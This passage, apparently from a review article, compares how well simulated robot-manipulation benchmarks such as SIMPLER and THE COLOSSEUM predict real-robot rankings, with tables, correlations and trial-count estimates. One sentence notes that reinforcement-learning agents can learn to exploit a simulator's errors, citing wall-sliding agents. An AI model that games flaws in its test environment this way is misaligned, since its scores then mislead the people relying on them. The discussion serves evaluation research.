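Li and colleagues also tried averaging each policy's score over many backgrounds, lighting conditions and table textures instead of matching one real scene. For the drawer tasks, this raised the rank violation from 0.055 to 0.321, because a policy that came fourth on the real robot came first in simulation.

Partial realism could also make a test less predictive. In a comparison of three policies on the drawer tasks, the rank violation was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.050 with everything matched, and 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the arm. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of the picture confused the policies. The differences come from only three policies, but they count against the assumption that adding natural signal always makes a test more predictive.

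Errors in some physical parameters mattered little. The correlation for picking up the can stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 when the researchers varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. But badly chosen stiffness and damping raised the rank violation from 0.031 to as much as 0.100.

### Whether the same changes hurt in both worlds

Li and colleagues next compared the effects of five visual changes on two versions of a policy called RT-1, one trained with data augmentation and one without. The table gives the average size of the change in success rate, in percentage points:

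| Change | No augmentation, simulated | No augmentation, real | Augmentation, simulated | Augmentation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.8 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lighting | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.0 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Table texture | 14.4 | 38.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| Camera position | 47.3 | 45.8 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

The correlation across the five changes was 0.83 without augmentation and 0.97 with it. For both versions, the camera change did the most harm in SIMPLER, as it did in reality. SIMPLER's main failure was on table texture, which harmed the version without augmentation far more in reality than in simulation.

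The figures don't show whether performance rose or fell with each change. In the simulator, the version without augmentation did better under every change of lighting than under the original light. The agreement on lighting therefore shows that changing it had a small effect in both the simulator and the real world, but not that it lowered performance in both.

Li and colleagues ran a stronger test by checking on a real robot a weakness they had first noticed in simulation. Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in up to 29 per cent of attempts when the arm was recoloured. Another policy, RT-1-X, succeeded in 51 to 65 per cent of attempts across the arm colours. To see whether the same pattern would appear outside simulation, the researchers covered the real arm in gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 per cent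 to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76 to 52 per cent. The two losses are similar in percentage points, but only Octo-Base failed completely, as had seemed possible from the simulation results.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated and real perturbations on a larger scale. The benchmark varies 20 robot-arm tasks in 14 ways, including changes to lighting, clutter, camera position, friction, mass, and the colour, texture and size of objects. The models' success rates fell by 30 to 50 per cent under single changes and by at least 75 per cent when all the changes were combined. None of the five models had learned by reinforcement learning. Four had learned by imitation, and the fifth used large pretrained models to plan movements without training on the tasks.

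To compare simulation with reality, the researchers 3D-printed the objects from four tasks and reproduced the changes with differently coloured copies, table mats, wallpaper and a coloured spotlight. They do not describe any real-world changes to friction or mass. They trained one model, PerAct, on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, and separately trained it on five real demonstrations per task and tested it in the real world.

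The average $R^2$ between the two sets of scores was 0.614, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set accounted for about 61% of the variation in the other. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78. Among individual changes, $R^2$ was lowest, at about 0.5, for the colour of the handled object, the table's texture and the camera's position, and highest, at 0.94, for the table's colour.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Pumacay and colleagues calculated $R^2$ for each change from success rates on the separate tasks. If sliding a block is easy and inserting a peg is hard in both simulation and the real world, $R^2$ will be high even for a change that has no effect. They also tested only one model, so the experiment can't show whether the benchmark ranks different policies correctly.

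### Learning in the simulator or from demonstrations

Of these three studies, only Kadian and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, and their study had the lowest correlation before they corrected the simulator. The way a policy learns may be part of the reason. An agent that practises millions of times in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the wall-sliding agents did. A policy trained on real demonstrations has no chance to do this, and its scores in simulation are more likely to be too low because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on, as evidently happened with Octo-Base. The good correlations from SIMPLER therefore do not necessarily hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

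Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, provide some evidence on what happens when a policy does practise in SIMPLER. They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning in one of two settings. One was SIMPLER, with copies of the four test tasks added. The other was a learned world model that generates video of what the robot's camera would see after each action, with a second model judging whether the task was complete. They then measured success on a real robot, in per cent:

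| Task | Demonstrations only | Then practice in SIMPLER | Then practice in generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40 | 34 | 58 |
| Close a drawer | 62 | 74 | 62 |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4 | 32 | 72 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8 | 40 | 78 |

The researchers describe the transfer from SIMPLER as poor, although the policy improved on three of the four tasks. The video model led to better results on three tasks, even though its training set did not include the test tasks. Evidently, a simulator that ranks finished policies well is not always the best one for training new policies.

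The same project used a new source of perturbations, an image-editing model called Nano Banana, which drew extra objects into photographs of the robot's workspace. The policy practised in videos that started from the edited photographs. These distractors are neither recordings nor the output of a hand-written rule. They take little work to make, and a designer can ask for any object without buying it or modelling it in 3D.

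But the evidence that training with distractors improves robustness comes from inside the world model, where the policy trained with them performed best on new edited photographs. On the ordinary tasks, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the version trained without distractors, a difference within the margin of error. One model drew the distractors, another predicted how they would move, and a third scored success, so a mistake shared by these models could pass unnoticed. For instance, if the generated video let a toy vanish whenever the gripper touched it, a clumsy policy would look robust. A few trials with real toys would be a more convincing check.

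### Real light and real clutter

A different group carried out tests of this kind. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested a two-armed robot with human-like hands, first under normal conditions and then with an extra lamp, with dimmed lights, and with a red book and a toy tower in the workspace. The policies had learned from demonstrations and differed only in the pretrained network that processed their images. The table gives average success rates over three tasks, in per cent:

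| Vision network | Normal | Extra lamp | Dimmed | Two added objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81 | 51 | 43 | 53 |
| MVP | 52 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 ViT | 36 | 22 | 24 | 28 |

CAIP, the researchers' own network, did best throughout. MVP was 16 points ahead of Qwen3.5 under normal conditions but behind it under every changed condition. Each average comes from only 36 trials, so MVP's original lead could be partly luck, but its losses of 35 to 47 points are too large for luck to explain.

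In this experiment, the results of a real test in normal conditions did not predict the ranking in a real test with different lamps. A simulated benchmark that perfectly reproduced the normal results would not have predicted it either. Robustness therefore has to be measured separately, even when testing on the actual machine.

The largest comparison is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Over 41 days in September and October 2026, operators ran 5,699 paired trials at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. In each trial, two of eight systems attempted the same task one after the other on the same robot, and the operator did not know which was which. Five were large robot models of the kind trained mainly on demonstrations, and three were general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra.

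The researchers compared real tests only with each other, but their results help show how much agreement to expect from a simulator. They repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two types of robot, the two rankings put about 85 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. On the third, a low-cost arm, they agreed on only 59 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50, and the correlation was 0.30.

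If a real test is noisy, even a perfect simulator will appear to disagree with it. In the standard model of measurement error, where each score is a true value plus independent noise, the highest correlation that a perfect predictor can reach with a noisy test is the square root of the correlation between two repetitions of that test. For the half-sized tests here, that gives roughly

$$\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55$$

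The limits would be somewhat higher for the full set of sites. A study might therefore have an excellent simulator but report a correlation of only 0.5 on the low-cost arm because it ran too few real trials.

The rankings also depended on the type of real-world test. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the five robot models on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on fixed tasks. The rank correlations with the open-ended trials were −0.20, −0.40 and 0.20 on the three robots. On one robot, π0.5 moved from last place to first. The rankings may have changed because the two tests used different tasks and different versions of the models, or by chance, since only five models were compared. Whatever the cause, a single benchmark ranking could not match both real-world rankings.

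### Cost, repeatability and coverage

Physical trials are slow. Each run in the study by Kadian and colleagues took about six minutes, and the whole set took 40.5 hours, compared with less than a minute in simulation. Small differences between policies require a great many runs. Suppose one policy succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and another in 50. With $n$ trials each, the standard error of the measured difference is

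$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 25 trials per policy, the uncertainty in the difference between the two policies is 14 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Reducing it to 5 points would take 196 trials per policy, or about 39 hours for both at six minutes a trial.

Choosing trials carefully can reduce the number needed. Nguyen and colleagues gave priority to the pairs of systems whose order was most uncertain. This method needed 400 to 500 comparisons to agree with the final ranking on about 90 per cent of pairs. Random choice needed about 1,000 comparisons to reach the same level and about 4,755 to reach 95 per cent. These figures measure agreement with a ranking drawn from the same 5,699 trials, so they probably make the ranking look more stable than it would be in a new round of testing. The project needed up to 30 full-time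 operators.

Physical tests can damage equipment as well. Li and colleagues report that operators stopped testing the barely trained policy on real drawers after two attempts because it might have broken the robot. In simulation, they could run as many trials as the test required because failures could not damage the robot.

Simulated tests also take work, because someone has to build each scene. Li and colleagues found that modelling the cabinet with its drawers took the most work. Once built, a SIMPLER scene runs about seven times as fast as the real task on one consumer graphics card, which is a useful speedup but far smaller than the one for navigation. Every laboratory can then repeat exactly the same episodes, which is impossible across physical sites.

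Physical sites have the advantage of variety. *RoboArena* (2025) describes more than 600 paired trials of seven policies at such sites, where evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings. It reports that the combined results ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a central location. SIMPLER, by contrast, covers mainly rigid objects seen by a fixed camera, and its pasted backgrounds do not reproduce the shadows that objects cast. It cannot test a policy that folds towels while its camera moves, however closely its simulated scores match real ones for drink cans.
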